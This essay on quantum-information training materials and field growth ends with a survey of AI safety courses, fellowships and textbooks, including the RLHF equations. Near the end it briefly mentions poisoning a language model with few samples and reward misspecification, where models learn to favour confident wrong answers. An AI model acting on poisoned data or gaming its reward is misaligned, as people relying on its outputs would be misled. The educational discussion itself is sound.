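His university offers a whole degree in quantum engineering. A third of its courses cover quantum technology, and the rest are ordinary electrical engineering, including control, signal processing and microelectronics. Employers seem to want roughly this mixture. *The Quantum Technology Job Market* (2025) cites interviews by Fox and colleagues with 21 companies, in which 90% highly valued coding and statistical methods for data analysis, 81% laboratory experience, 76% electronics, and 62% quantum algorithms and computer science. The sample was small, and the companies may have stressed the skills they had most trouble finding. But much of what they asked for belongs in an ordinary science or engineering degree, so a course in quantum information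 doesn't have to teach all of it.

Master's programmes promise more direct preparation for jobs. Kushimo, Holt and Talal (2026), in *Program-Level Curriculum Analysis of U.S. Quantum Master's Degrees; Implications for Workforce Preparation*, examined all 15 American master's degrees devoted wholly to quantum technology that they could find in late 2025. They scored each course from 0 to 2 on five technical skills and added up the points for each programme. Theory typically accounted for between a quarter and a half of the total. Five programmes included industry internships, five had research laboratory work, one had a final project, and four advertised no practical component.

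Kushimo and colleagues worked from public course descriptions and counted every elective, though no student takes them all. Their scores therefore describe what universities offer, and a determined student could put together a much more practical degree than the average score suggests. Universities are also adding programmes quickly, and by May 2026 there were 24 at 19 institutions.

*The USRA Feynman Quantum Academy* (2025) goes further and reports broad agreement in the literature that quantum education does not meet industry's needs. It describes an internship programme, which gives it a reason to emphasize the gap. Industry's needs are also hard to define exactly. *Categorization of Roles in the Quantum Industry* (2025), based on 42 interviews at 23 companies, found that job titles varied so much between companies that it had to classify jobs by tasks and skills.

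### Who can take a course

A student's chance of taking any of these courses depends heavily on the university. Piña and colleagues found degree programmes, minors or certificates in the field at only 61 of the 1,456 institutions they studied. Of those 61, 54 grant doctorates, and 28 states had no institution with such a programme. A third of all the institutions listed no course that mentioned the word "quantum". More than half of these were two-year colleges, where few students would expect to study quantum mechanics, but 119 were four-year colleges. An earlier regression study that Piña and colleagues cite found that research-intensive universities were about nine times as likely as others to offer a course in quantum information.

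These counts can miss new courses, because catalogues are often out of date and may list a new course under a title such as "special topics". But the sample favoured institutions that are strong in science, so courses are probably less common in the country as a whole than in the sample.

*Investigating Opportunities for Growth and Increased Diversity in Quantum Information Science* (2025) recommends adding quantum information to existing engineering courses and helping institutions without doctoral programmes develop their own courses. A two-week unit is much cheaper than a new course, and a college can start with the teachers it has, though they may need help. Franz, a non-specialist, found the research literature hard to read and wrote, "I worry that my curriculum is 20 years out of date". Free notes and online schools reach students anywhere, but they don't provide a local teacher who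 can answer questions and write a recommendation letter.

### Standardizing from above

Preskill, Nielsen and Chuang influenced other courses because teachers liked and chose to use their materials. The European Competence Framework for Quantum Technologies, which researchers developed in the European Union, instead lists the knowledge and skills that people in the quantum workforce might need, sorted into eight domains, including sensors and imaging. Universities can use the list to describe their programmes and find gaps, and employers can use it to describe jobs. The framework's developers have questioned experts and companies, and in 2025 they published an extension with proficiency levels and qualification profiles.

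A framework like this can correct a bias that textbooks pass on. Someone who plans a course from the framework has to decide whether to include sensing, a topic they would not think of if they worked from Mermin's table of contents. The framework has also proved useful outside Europe. Meyer and colleagues describe a study that used it to check the prescribed computer engineering curriculum in the Philippines for gaps.

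But a list of skills contains no explanations or exercises. Two universities can both tick "quantum error correction" even if one spends an hour on it and the other half a term. The 2022 survey has the same weakness. The framework also changes often, which keeps it current but makes it hard to follow for a university that takes two years to approve a degree. Kushimo and colleagues consider it an open question whether the framework would suit the United States, where universities set their own curricula.

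More uniform courses would make it easier to write good textbooks and to compare results between universities. But after the 2021 survey, Meyer and colleagues warned against letting standardization eliminate the differences between disciplines. Carl had recruited a computer scientist to teach with him, partly to show students the material from several angles. A common list of topics can still allow this if it leaves teachers free to choose the order and the examples.

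### AI and the first research problem

AI is changing the step from exercises to research. Scott Aaronson, in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), describes AI use in research as standard. AI-assisted work has proved that QIP(2) = PSPACE, which means that a quantum computer exchanging two messages with an all-powerful but untrustworthy helper can check the answer to any problem that an ordinary computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory. A supervisor choosing a modest open problem for a student now has to consider that a model may solve it first. Most of Nielsen and Chuang's exercises take a person a few minutes and a model less, so a lecturer can no longer infer much from a correct homework solution. Teachers have published little firm evidence on what to do instead. Meyer and colleagues, whose guide covers work up to the end of 2025, list one project that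 uses AI to write personalized lesson plans, and note that it has few conclusive results so far. The engineer with the diamond experiment already insists that students write every line of their simulations themselves, so that they work out how to turn the theory into a program. Students could also look for mistakes in AI-written derivations, perhaps starting with Preskill's 14 unchecked lectures.

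## How much the training materials contributed to the field's growth

University courses still use the notation in Nielsen and Chuang's book, and many researchers first encountered the subject in Preskill's notes, but this doesn't show that either text caused the field to grow. Governments and physicists had other reasons to take up quantum information after 1994, and the field might have grown about as fast with worse texts. A first test is to compare when each text appeared with when the field grew, since a text can't have caused growth that began before it was available.

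### How a field joins up

In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015), Luís Bettencourt, a physicist, and David Kaiser, a physicist and historian at MIT, looked for the moment when scattered research groups become a field. They drew co-authorship networks for nine subjects, from string theory to bird flu, linking any two authors who had written a paper together. A young subject consists of separate clusters of authors. As people from different groups write together, the clusters merge until one, the giant component, contains most of the authors.

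Bettencourt and Kaiser put the turning point where the clusters outside the largest one are most uneven in size. Until then, medium-sized clusters keep growing, and afterwards the largest absorbs them. Their quantum computing database has 8,946 papers by 7,518 authors from 1967 to 2005, and the turning point came at 171 authors.

In most of these fields, links multiply faster than authors. With N authors there are about E·N^α links, where E and α are constants for each field. Every link has two ends, so the average number of co-authors per author is

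⟨k⟩ = 2E·N^(α−1).

For quantum computing, E is 0.38 and α is 1.22. With 171 authors, N^(α−1) is 171^0.22, or 3.10, so the average is 2 × 0.38 × 3.10 = 2.36. The average rises by about 16% each time the number of authors doubles, and the formula gives 5.4 for 7,518 authors. If α were 1, the average would not change with the number of authors.

The measured average at 171 authors was 2.85, which means about 244 links instead of the formula's 201. Bettencourt and Kaiser acknowledge that the formula runs low for small networks. An earlier draft, *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, reported an average of 2.20 at the same size. Both versions give the figure of 171 authors, but string theory's threshold went from 79 authors in the draft to 915 in the later version, so these numbers can depend heavily on method.

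Most authors are still outside the largest cluster at the threshold. Bettencourt and Kaiser fitted a curve to all nine fields, relating a field's size to the share of its authors in the largest cluster at the threshold. For a field of 171 authors, the curve gives about 11%, or 19 people. The fit is rough, but the merging has clearly only begun at the threshold.

Across the nine fields, the number of authors at which a field starts to join up ranges from 18 for bird flu to 6,285 for sustainability science. Eighteen authors are too few to justify a textbook, so a field can evidently start to join up without one.

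Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, independently tested the idea on 189,000 condensed matter preprints. Software sorted the papers into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, without using author information. Twenty-two topics, including quantum computing, went from scattered clusters to a dense giant component. Randomly chosen sets of papers behaved quite differently.

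Citron and Way also removed links between coauthors who had stopped publishing together. In some topics, this slowed or prevented the merging of groups into a giant component, but quantum computing looked almost the same when links expired after five or ten years, so its authors must have kept renewing their collaborations. They warn that a field without a giant component may still be well established, because groups in some subjects rarely collaborate with one another. Their data cover only the quantum computing papers that authors filed under condensed matter.

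### Dating the take-off

Bettencourt and Kaiser give no calendar year for the 171-author point, but two of their earlier works come close to dating it. In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008), Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues compared the numbers of new papers and new authors each year. In quantum computing, the two rose in proportion until "around 1994–1995", after which papers grew faster than authors. They attribute the change to Shor's and Grover's algorithms and the first NMR experiments, but Chuang's first experimental run of a quantum algorithm was in 1997, too late to explain a change in 1994 or 1995.

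In *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008) found that the co-authorship network grew slightly before 1994–95 but did not become denser. They attributed this to the lack of a unified conceptual framework.

A footnote in the first of these is hard to reconcile with the date. According to the footnote, the faster growth in papers applies only once about 1,000 new authors join in a year. At that rate, the eleven years from 1995 to 2005 would have added about 11,000 authors, but the database has 7,518. The error is probably in the footnote, because the report to the Department of Energy gives the same date for a different measure.

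The network therefore began to grow denser two or three years before Preskill posted his first notes in autumn 1997, and five or six years before the textbook appeared. It probably passed the threshold in 1995 or 1996. A later date is possible, but if the field had only 171 authors in autumn 1997, their number must have grown by nearly 60% a year to reach 7,518 by the end of 2005.

Caves judges the field's maturity by counting its review articles. This can confirm that a field has results worth summarizing, but it will always date the field's beginning too late, because reviews appear after the research they cover.

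The notes and the textbook almost certainly did not start the growth, but they may have affected most of it, because the first 171 authors make up only 2% of those in the database by 2005.

### What co-authorship leaves out

Co-authorship is a poor measure of training. Two students who learned from the same notes have no link in a co-authorship network unless they write a paper together. A student who writes a paper with a supervisor is linked to the whole group, even if the student learned everything in person. Someone who worked through Nielsen and Chuang alone and then published alone would appear as an isolated point and make the field look less connected.

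In their 2008 report, Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute the merging to the movement of postdocs. A postdoc changes institution every few years and, by writing with both old and new colleagues, links two groups that had no connection before. Guifré Vidal, who was in Barcelona, Innsbruck and Caltech within five years, could have linked three. Postdocs would connect groups in this way regardless of which textbooks or lecture notes anyone had read.

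A giant component in a collaboration network doesn't prove that a field has a shared body of knowledge. The whole of arXiv and the whole US patent register go through similar transitions, and neither is a single field. The absence of a giant component may be more informative. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) includes cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature. Cold fusion attracted 1,637 authors, nearly ten times as many as quantum computing had when its giant component formed, but they never formed one. Nobody had found an experiment or theory that others could build on, so a good textbook would not have helped. Quantum computing had Shor's algorithm and, soon after, error-correcting codes.

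### The training delay

The 2008 population study also estimates how long newcomers take to start publishing. Bettencourt and colleagues adapted a model of epidemics, in which people are susceptible to an idea, then exposed to it, then "infected" (publishing on it), and finally recovered. If S people are susceptible and I are publishing, out of a total of N, then the number newly exposed each year is

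βSI/N,

where β measures how effective contact is. Exposed people start to publish at a rate κ, so without further contact their training lasts 1/κ years on average. For quantum computing, the best fit gives κ = 0.41, or 2.4 years. Repeated contact with people already publishing shortens this.

At that pace, a student who started on Preskill's notes in autumn 1997 would publish in early 2000, and an early reader of the textbook would publish in 2003. The data end in 2005, so any effect of the book could appear in barely three years of data.

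The delay also suggests that the early growth came from researchers who already had most of the skills, such as atomic physicists who worked with trapped ions. Students who took up the subject because of Shor's result in April 1994 could hardly have been publishing in large numbers by 1995. Students came later, and they needed notes and a textbook more than the earlier researchers did.

A single set of constants fits the number of authors up to 2005, with no added boost in 1997 or 2000. This counts against a large, sudden effect from either text, but the evidence is weak because a model with nine adjustable numbers and a chosen starting year could easily fit the data even if the texts had a gradual effect. Some of the fitted values are also hard to believe, such as the ten months for which a typical author publishes on quantum computing. The model predicted that growth would start to level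 off within five to ten years, but quant-ph kept growing.

Ideas may take much longer to cross between disciplines. *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?* (Kiss, Broom and colleagues, 2009) followed research on kinesin, a protein that moves cargo inside cells, as it spread from biochemistry to other subjects. The paper treated whole disciplines as the units that catch an idea, and estimated a delay of either 4 or 15.5 years, depending on how the model's fit was judged. A textbook written for several disciplines, such as Nielsen and Chuang's, might shorten such a delay, but nobody seems to have measured whether theirs did.

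### Feynman diagrams and learning from people

The best evidence on whether physicists can learn a technique from texts comes from the older case of Feynman diagrams, line drawings that each stand for one term in a calculation of how particles interact. Simple corrections in the quantum theory of electromagnetism involve about ten terms, but more accurate calculations involve nearly a thousand. Physicists had no reliable way to keep track of them before Richard Feynman introduced the drawings in the late 1940s. Few of his first listeners understood him, according to a Physics Today review of *Drawing Theories Apart*, Kaiser's book on how the diagrams spread. Freeman Dyson, a younger colleague, showed how to use them systematically.

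Kaiser used letters, lecture notes, preprints and interviews to reconstruct who learned Feynman diagrams from whom during their first six years in the United States and Britain, and worked with colleagues on Japan and the Soviet Union. *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005) uses the results in an epidemic model. It reports only one known case in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union in which physicists learned to use the diagrams from articles or textbooks alone. Almost everyone else had repeated contact with people who already used them.

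Even experts had trouble with the published papers. In 1949, Enrico Fermi complained that he could not make sense of a recent paper by Hans Bethe, with whom he had worked closely during the war, and so could not reproduce the calculation (Kaiser's book, quoted in drossbucket's *Book Review*, 2021).

Young theorists learned to use Feynman diagrams at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the director, Robert Oppenheimer, had just increased the number of theory postdocs by 60%. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020), the institute's new building was unfinished when Dyson arrived in autumn 1948, so the postdocs all shared one big office. They then took the diagrams with them to their next jobs.

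The spread of Feynman diagrams in the Soviet Union was close to a natural experiment on the effect of personal contact. The Cold War cut off informal contact with American physicists a few months before the diagrams appeared, and Soviet physicists adopted them at a comparable rate only after long visits resumed in 1955. But Soviet physicists also faced resistance from their own institutions and had less access to information in general, so the lack of visits was not the only difference. The diagrams spread fastest in Japan, where physicists had both contact and texts. Several Japanese physicists visited Princeton, and a new association of particle theorists circulated a newsletter and preprints.

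Textbooks published later in the 1950s spread Feynman diagrams further among graduate students. The people who had earlier failed to learn the diagrams from print had research papers written for specialists, with no exercises and little explanation. Quantum information also spread first through personal contact, and a standard textbook followed about six years after the breakthrough. Its theory may be easier to learn from a book than the diagrams were, if Mermin is right that a computer scientist needs only a few lectures' worth of quantum mechanics. But a reader can't learn laboratory skills, such as keeping an ion in a trap, from Nielsen and Chuang.

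### Other causes of the growth

The dates rule out some explanations for the take-off, though not for later growth.

| Possible cause | Date | Early enough for 1994–95? |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists looking for new problems | collider cancelled in 1993 | yes |
| Shor's factoring algorithm | April 1994 | yes |
| Error correction and fault tolerance | 1995–96 | barely |
| Defence funding | paying for visitors to Caltech by 1997 | unclear |
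| Preskill's notes | from autumn 1997 | no |
| Caltech's quantum information institute | funded from 2000 | no |
| Nielsen and Chuang's textbook | 2000 | no |

Of the possible explanations for the field's growth, Shor's algorithm fits best. It came at the right time, mattered to people outside physics, and gave researchers from several disciplines a common problem. But it may not be the whole explanation. In their epidemic model, Bettencourt and colleagues had the pool of potential recruits start growing in 1990, four years before Shor's result, because that year best fit the data. They note that other versions of the model might work as well.

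The field's early start would make sense if physicists were already looking for a new subject, as Preskill was. Shor's factoring algorithm helps to explain why some chose quantum computing over other subjects, and error correction then gave them a reason to stay. Without an answer to Landauer's objection about errors, quantum computing might have remained a curiosity for theorists, and experimenters would have had little reason to spend years building qubits.

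Defence funding is difficult to separate from Shor's algorithm, because governments were concerned about a machine that could break RSA. The algorithm changed the field partly through the money it attracted, which paid for Kitaev's 1997 visit to Caltech, for example. Funding can also produce the network effect directly, by paying for postdocs who move between groups. Bettencourt and colleagues suspected that the rapid growth in quantum computing papers was due to heavy funding and media attention.

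Caltech's institute for quantum information received about a million dollars a year from 2000. Preskill deliberately put computer scientists and physicists in shared offices, as had happened by accident in Princeton because of an unfinished building. A physicist who did not understand a complexity class could ask the person at the next desk. The field was already growing when the institute opened, and the institute's effect at Caltech is hard to separate from that of Nielsen and Chuang's textbook, which came out the same year. A student there could have used the textbook and Preskill's notes and talked to Kitaev in the same week.

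The texts probably contributed most at universities with no specialist in the field, where some students may not have been able to enter it at all without them. At Caltech, the texts saved time for people who could have asked an expert. This is a guess based on how the materials worked, and nobody has yet tested it against data on who entered the field.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

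The easiest step would be to date the threshold properly. The quant-ph listings include authors' names and submission dates, so a researcher could rebuild the network month by month and see when the largest cluster began to absorb the others.

Data on where first-time authors worked could help separate the effect of the texts from that of personal contact. If people mostly learned from one another, new authors should appear mainly at universities that already had someone in the field, or among that person's former students and postdocs. If the texts mattered, the share of new authors from places with no earlier author should rise two or three years after 1997, and again two or three years after 2000. The internet was also making papers easier to get in those years, so the test would need a comparison with a similar field that had no standard notes or textbook.

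Researchers' publications from before they entered the field would help to separate the other causes of its growth. If many recruits of the mid-1990s had been particle theorists, that would support the idea that physicists were looking for new problems. If the numbers of computer scientists, atomic physicists and particle theorists entering the field rose at the same time, that would point to Shor's algorithm as the cause. Grant records could show whether groups grew before or after they received defence money.

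Citation counts would not show how much people learned from the texts. Kaiser faced the same problem with Feynman diagrams, because some authors cited the original papers without using the diagrams and others used them without citing anything. He and his colleagues therefore went through the main physics journals page by page. Researchers could similarly search quantum information papers for conventions typical of one text, possibly the unsquared fidelity in Nielsen and Chuang. If the book trained newcomers directly, its definition should become more common in their first papers after 2000, especially at universities without a specialist. Students could also have learned the definition from a supervisor who had read the book, so this test would work best for those without a supervisor in the field.

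Interviews could fill some of the gaps, since many people who entered the field between 1995 and 2005 are still working. The readers who thank Preskill for his notes are mostly those who succeeded, so an interviewer would also need to find people who started on the notes or the textbook, got stuck and went into something else. The interviewer would need to ask them whether they had anyone to discuss the material with.

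## Training materials and the question of a common curriculum in AI safety

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and includes work on aligning their goals with human intentions. Like quantum information in the mid-1990s, the field attracts people from several disciplines, who first have to find out what to read. But it has far more organised training than quantum information had then. In late 2026 a newcomer could take a free online course, read either of two free textbooks, or apply for a month of programming exercises in London or a paid research fellowship lasting a few months. No single text has become standard, and there are reasonable arguments for and against having one.

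### From a free course to a fellowship

Many newcomers start with BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that calls its courses the main entry point into the field. The courses grew out of one that Richard Ngo designed. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* describes a version in which groups of four to six people met for an hour and a half a week over eight weeks. Roughly the first half of the course covered the arguments for working on the problem, and the second half covered proposed technical solutions.

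Most people now start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour introduction to artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can do) and to ways of steering its development. It is for policy experts, engineers and newcomers. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours and is for researchers, engineers and students who know roughly how developers train language models. Applicants who don't know this can learn enough from a two-hour preparatory course. Both of the longer courses are free. Participants read and write for two or three hours before each session, then join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion with a specialist.

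BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, but it is hard to tell how many now work in the field. On its technical course page, BlueDot says "100s" of them are working on making AI go well. In a copy of its homepage on another site, it claims that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, which would be about 2,500 people if the rate applied to everyone. The 25% may cover only some cohorts, or a wider range of jobs. Neither figure shows what the graduates would have done without the course.

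ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is much smaller and more selective. About 370 people applied for 30 places in its seventh round, which ran in London in January and February 2026. Applicants took a coding test and an interview, and 29 people took part. Seven of them had a doctorate or were working on one, and seven had spent over a year as software engineers. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spent a week each on mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour; reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding some of its outputs; and evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. They spent the last week on their own projects.

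ARENA asked participants to rate their skills out of ten before and after the course. The average rose from 3.7 to 7.0 for interpretability, from 4.0 to 7.0 for reinforcement learning and from 4.5 to 7.9 for evaluations. People who enjoyed a course may overrate what they learned, and these participants gave this one 9.7 out of 10. To allow for errors, ARENA asked them at the end whether they had misjudged their starting level. Roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. A short programming test before and after the course would have been better evidence, and ARENA already gives applicants one.

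At the end, four participants were being considered for jobs in technical AI safety, and another 24 were applying or planned to. But participants' average confidence that this was the right career rose only from 8.3 to 8.7, so most had arrived nearly convinced. By the autumn, ARENA was running its ninth round.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) works more like an apprenticeship. Fellows do full-time research for 10 to 12 weeks with one or more mentors, who come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from independent groups. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows can then apply for another six to twelve months, and about 80% of recent applicants got the extension. A cohort has around 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so fellows get the kind of personal contact through which physicists learned Feynman diagrams. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200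 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing, which comes to more than $5 million for 120 fellows before the housing.

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Earlier, when it had supported over 500 researchers, it put the share working in AI safety and security at about 80%. But MATS picks people who already want such work and are likely to be good at it, so many of them might have found it anyway. In 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had affected their careers. The 123 who replied were disproportionately successful and engaged, as the people who analysed the survey acknowledge, and they could only guess how their careers would have gone without MATS.

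### Textbooks and university courses

One of the two textbooks is *AI Safety Atlas*, which Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) wrote at the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) with money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. CeSIA publishes it online with suggested learning paths, videos and materials for teachers. Some courses and universities began using it while it was unfinished.

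Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is available in print and as a free download. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* announced the book together with an online course, which first ran from July to October 2024. The table of contents in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* starts with malicious use, competitive races to build AI, accidents and failings inside organizations, and "rogue" AIs, then moves on to how AI works. Course participants spend the last four weeks on a project. The best projects from 2025, according to *Featured Projects*, included work on detecting attacks on groups of AI agents, on helping insiders to ensure AI safety, and on whether China will centralize its computing power, a range of topics that would be hard to cover in one exam.

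University teachers approach AI safety in quite different ways. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, explains in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that he built his course around measurement and scale. He argues that AI researchers have repeatedly improved whatever they could measure, but that safety is harder to measure because it can depend on worst cases or on how people and several AI systems interact. He stresses scale because AI systems keep growing in resources, abilities and influence.

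*AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026) is a lecture in a Stanford course on trust and safety, the work of preventing abuse on online services. It covers misuse, the safeguards companies build into models, the difference between leading commercial models and those anyone can download, and regulation. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group with no homework, starts with where AI is heading and how a model might end up with the wrong goals. Someone who attended only Stamos's lecture and someone who attended only the first weeks at MIT could both say they had studied AI safety, yet have learned little of the same material.

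### How far the syllabuses agree

The table compares three syllabuses: the outline in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*; the current outline of BlueDot's technical course, from *The technical challenge with AI*; and ARENA's timetable for January 2026. The comparison is based mainly on unit titles, so a topic marked "none" may still come up in a reading.

| Topic | BlueDot, 2023 | BlueDot, 2026 | ARENA, 2026 |
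|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning basics | introductory unit | separate two-hour course | optional week |
| Why advanced AI might be dangerous | three units | one unit | none |
| Training with rewards and human feedback | none | part of a unit | one week |
| Overseeing AI on tasks too hard for people to check | two units | part of a unit | none |
| Evaluations | none | one unit | one week |
| Interpretability | one unit | one unit | one week |
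| Limiting the damage if a model is unsafe | none | one unit | none |
| Governance | one unit | none | none |
| Agent foundations | one unit | none | none |
| Careers and projects | one unit | one unit | one week |

All three include machine learning, interpretability, and some help with careers or projects. The two courses from 2026 also both cover evaluations and training with human feedback. But courses can require very different amounts of work on the same topic. BlueDot's unit on interpretability has 2 hours and 35 minutes of material, plus the discussion, after which a graduate could explain what interpretability researchers are trying to do. ARENA's participants spend a week writing code and could then start doing interpretability research themselves.

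BlueDot's syllabus changed a great deal in three years. In 2023 it had separate units on two ways training can go wrong. In reward misspecification, developers reward something other than what they want. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns a goal that fits the training examples but makes it act wrongly in new situations. The current outline has one unit on the whole problem. The MIT group kept a similar division between "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". BlueDot's technical course no longer covers governance, but its strategy course covers how governments and companies might respond to advanced AI.

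### The case for a common curriculum

Grey, Segerie and their team make the most direct case for a common text. On the Manifund page where they request money for *AI Safety Atlas*, they argue that courses rely on "a patchwork of many external links" that differ in depth and style. The training data session in BlueDot Impact's *Training safer models*, for example, lists four readings, including *Deep Ignorance* and an article on how a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size. A beginner has to work out how they fit together. The team adds that every newcomer spends hours piecing together the same understanding, and that this time could go into research.

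ARENA's survey gives a rough idea of how much time good organisation can save. Participants estimated that learning the material from the four-week programme alone would have taken them about 9.4 weeks. Across 29 people, the difference adds up to about three years of work. But participants had teaching assistants, visiting researchers and one another as well as the exercises, so a textbook alone would save less.

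A common curriculum can also spread without anyone imposing it. In *Running versions of our courses*, BlueDot Impact lets local groups teach from its syllabuses and offers them its discussion documents and most of its software. It asks only that they don't present their version as BlueDot's own. A student group with no specialist can therefore start a course within weeks by adapting this material, much as teachers elsewhere adapted Preskill's notes. If many groups do this, BlueDot's choice of topics will become the common curriculum by default.

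### The case against

That is also the main worry, because most newcomers may never encounter a topic that BlueDot drops. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, had its own unit in 2023. In the comments on *How educational courses help build fields*, a reader calls dropping it "quite a reasonable decision", since advanced AI may arrive too soon for such slow work to help, and most participants would wonder why they had to learn it. The comments also include a suggestion for a separate, more technical course. Dropping the unit seems right for any one course, but someone who would have been good at agent foundations is unlikely to sign up for a separate course on a subject they have never heard of.

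A common curriculum could also pass on one community's assumptions. ARENA prefers applicants who are likely to pursue AI safety, and advertises mainly on the 80,000 Hours job board, on its mailing list and in Slack groups for people already interested. This is sensible for a small programme that wants its graduates to stay in the field, but it means ARENA hears mostly from people who already accept the reasons for the work, so it will seldom learn which arguments fail to convince others. BlueDot describes the typical applicant for its strategy course as someone who doubts that the companies building AGI have a serious plan. A machine learning researcher who thinks they have one might feel that the course takes the answer for granted.

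One reply is that a textbook makes assumptions easier to criticize. A reading list can favour one view without anyone having to defend it, whereas Hendrycks had to give his reasons in his textbook. Barak, who endorsed the book, recommends it even to people who disagree with some of its arguments. The Center for AI Safety describes its approach as interdisciplinary because it thinks safety is more than a machine learning problem. A broader author list would also help, since a single author or organisation can't represent everyone.

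A third objection comes from the Atlas's own draft chapter *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, which acknowledges that new insights could overturn many of the textbook's high-level claims and that safety research lacks clear feedback on whether it is making progress. BlueDot's experience supports this, since by 2024 it was telling people to take the 2023 course only if they were already part-way through it.

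Authors can keep revising an online text, as Preskill did with his notes. This keeps it current for new readers but weakens the reason for having a common text, because people who studied in different years will have learned different things. An organisation could avoid this by keeping a small core fixed and revising everything else, if it could agree on the core.

None of these arguments refers to quantum information. When Nielsen and Chuang wrote their book, that field had three advantages, each of which AI safety has in part: an agreed formal core, exercises with checkable answers, and foundations that changed more slowly than the research.

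### A formal core, mostly from machine learning

People who work on quantum information agree on what a state, an operation and a measurement are. The closest equivalent in AI safety is the mathematics of training models, which comes from machine learning and statistics. For example, BlueDot, ARENA and the MIT group all teach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ARENA calls the dominant alignment method in use, and a lecture at UC San Diego presents it in two steps.

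First, people compare pairs of answers to the same question. Developers then give each answer a score r, chosen so that the probability of somebody preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B three times out of four, r_A − r_B must be ln 3, or about 1.1. If they also prefer B to C three times out of four, r_B − r_C is ln 3 as well. Then r_A − r_C is 2 ln 3, or ln 9, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to C nine times out of ten. Developers can't score every possible answer this way, so they train a second model to predict the scores.

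In the second step, they adjust the language model to get higher scores. If it produces output u with probability π(u), its average score is

V = Σ π(u) r(u),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Changing the model's parameters changes π but not r. The gradient of π (its rate of change with respect to the parameters) equals π times the gradient of log π, so

∇V = Σ π(u) ∇log π(u) r(u).

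There are far too many possible outputs to add up. But the right-hand side is an average over outputs that the model produces, so a program can estimate it by generating a sample. This result is the policy gradient theorem. In practice, outputs with high scores become more likely.

A physicist and a computer scientist can both check this and will get the same answer, but that doesn't establish whether the resulting model is aligned. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by three to one. No set of scores fits, because the three differences have to add up to zero and here each would have to be ln 3. Such circles may be rare, but people might also prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Confident wrong answers will then score higher, and nothing in the equations shows the error. For this reason, the session on the method in BlueDot Impact's *Training safer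 models* includes a reading on its problems.

Concepts specific to safety are much less settled. Barak points out that behaviour such as cheating is not always easy to define. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to divide up the subject. A postdoctoral researcher who posted *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* called it certainly imperfect and probably biased towards familiar areas, and a commenter replied that another group had made a similar one the year before. Agent foundations, the topic BlueDot removed, might have supplied a formal core, because it tried to give goals and decisions the kind of exact definitions that quantum information has for states and measurements.

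A course could still teach the mathematics of training and evaluation as common knowledge, but universities already teach much of this in ordinary machine learning courses.

### Exercises with checkable answers

ARENA shows that good exercises are possible in a large part of AI safety. In the interpretability week, participants build and train a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and reproduce results from well-known papers. One result concerns induction heads, parts of a model that detect a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did the first time. If a participant's code fails to find them, the code usually contains a mistake. In the reinforcement learning week, participants write agents that learn to play simple games or control simple machines, and they can see whether the agents improve.

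A student can check the policy gradient theorem on paper as well. Suppose a model gives answer A, which scores 1, with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and otherwise gives answer B, which scores 0. The average score is then p, and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 when p is 0.8. The theorem gives the same number. The model produces A 80% of the time, and the derivative of log p is 1 − p, or 0.2, so A contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16. B contributes nothing because its score is 0.

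In ARENA's material on evaluations, participants learn to describe a threat, write questions with the help of a language model, and test an AI agent. They can confirm that the program runs and that the questions are clear, but not that a model that passes is safe, because it might behave differently with a question nobody thought to ask.

Choosing a good research problem is the hardest skill to set exercises on. BlueDot's technical course ends with participants choosing a focus and writing a one-page plan, which others can discuss but nobody can mark as correct. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an attempt to grade this skill. About 394 of the roughly 600 applicants who reached the third stage for empirical research in summer 2026 evaluated an imaginary research direction. Graders scored each applicant and placed most in one of four levels, from "exceeds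 expectations" to "below expectations". They used a fifth label, "Cheated", for applicants who had misused AI tools.

Such grades are only as good as experts' agreement about what makes a good project, which Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured in *TASTE*. They had an AI model write 135 proposals for safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each set of three, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

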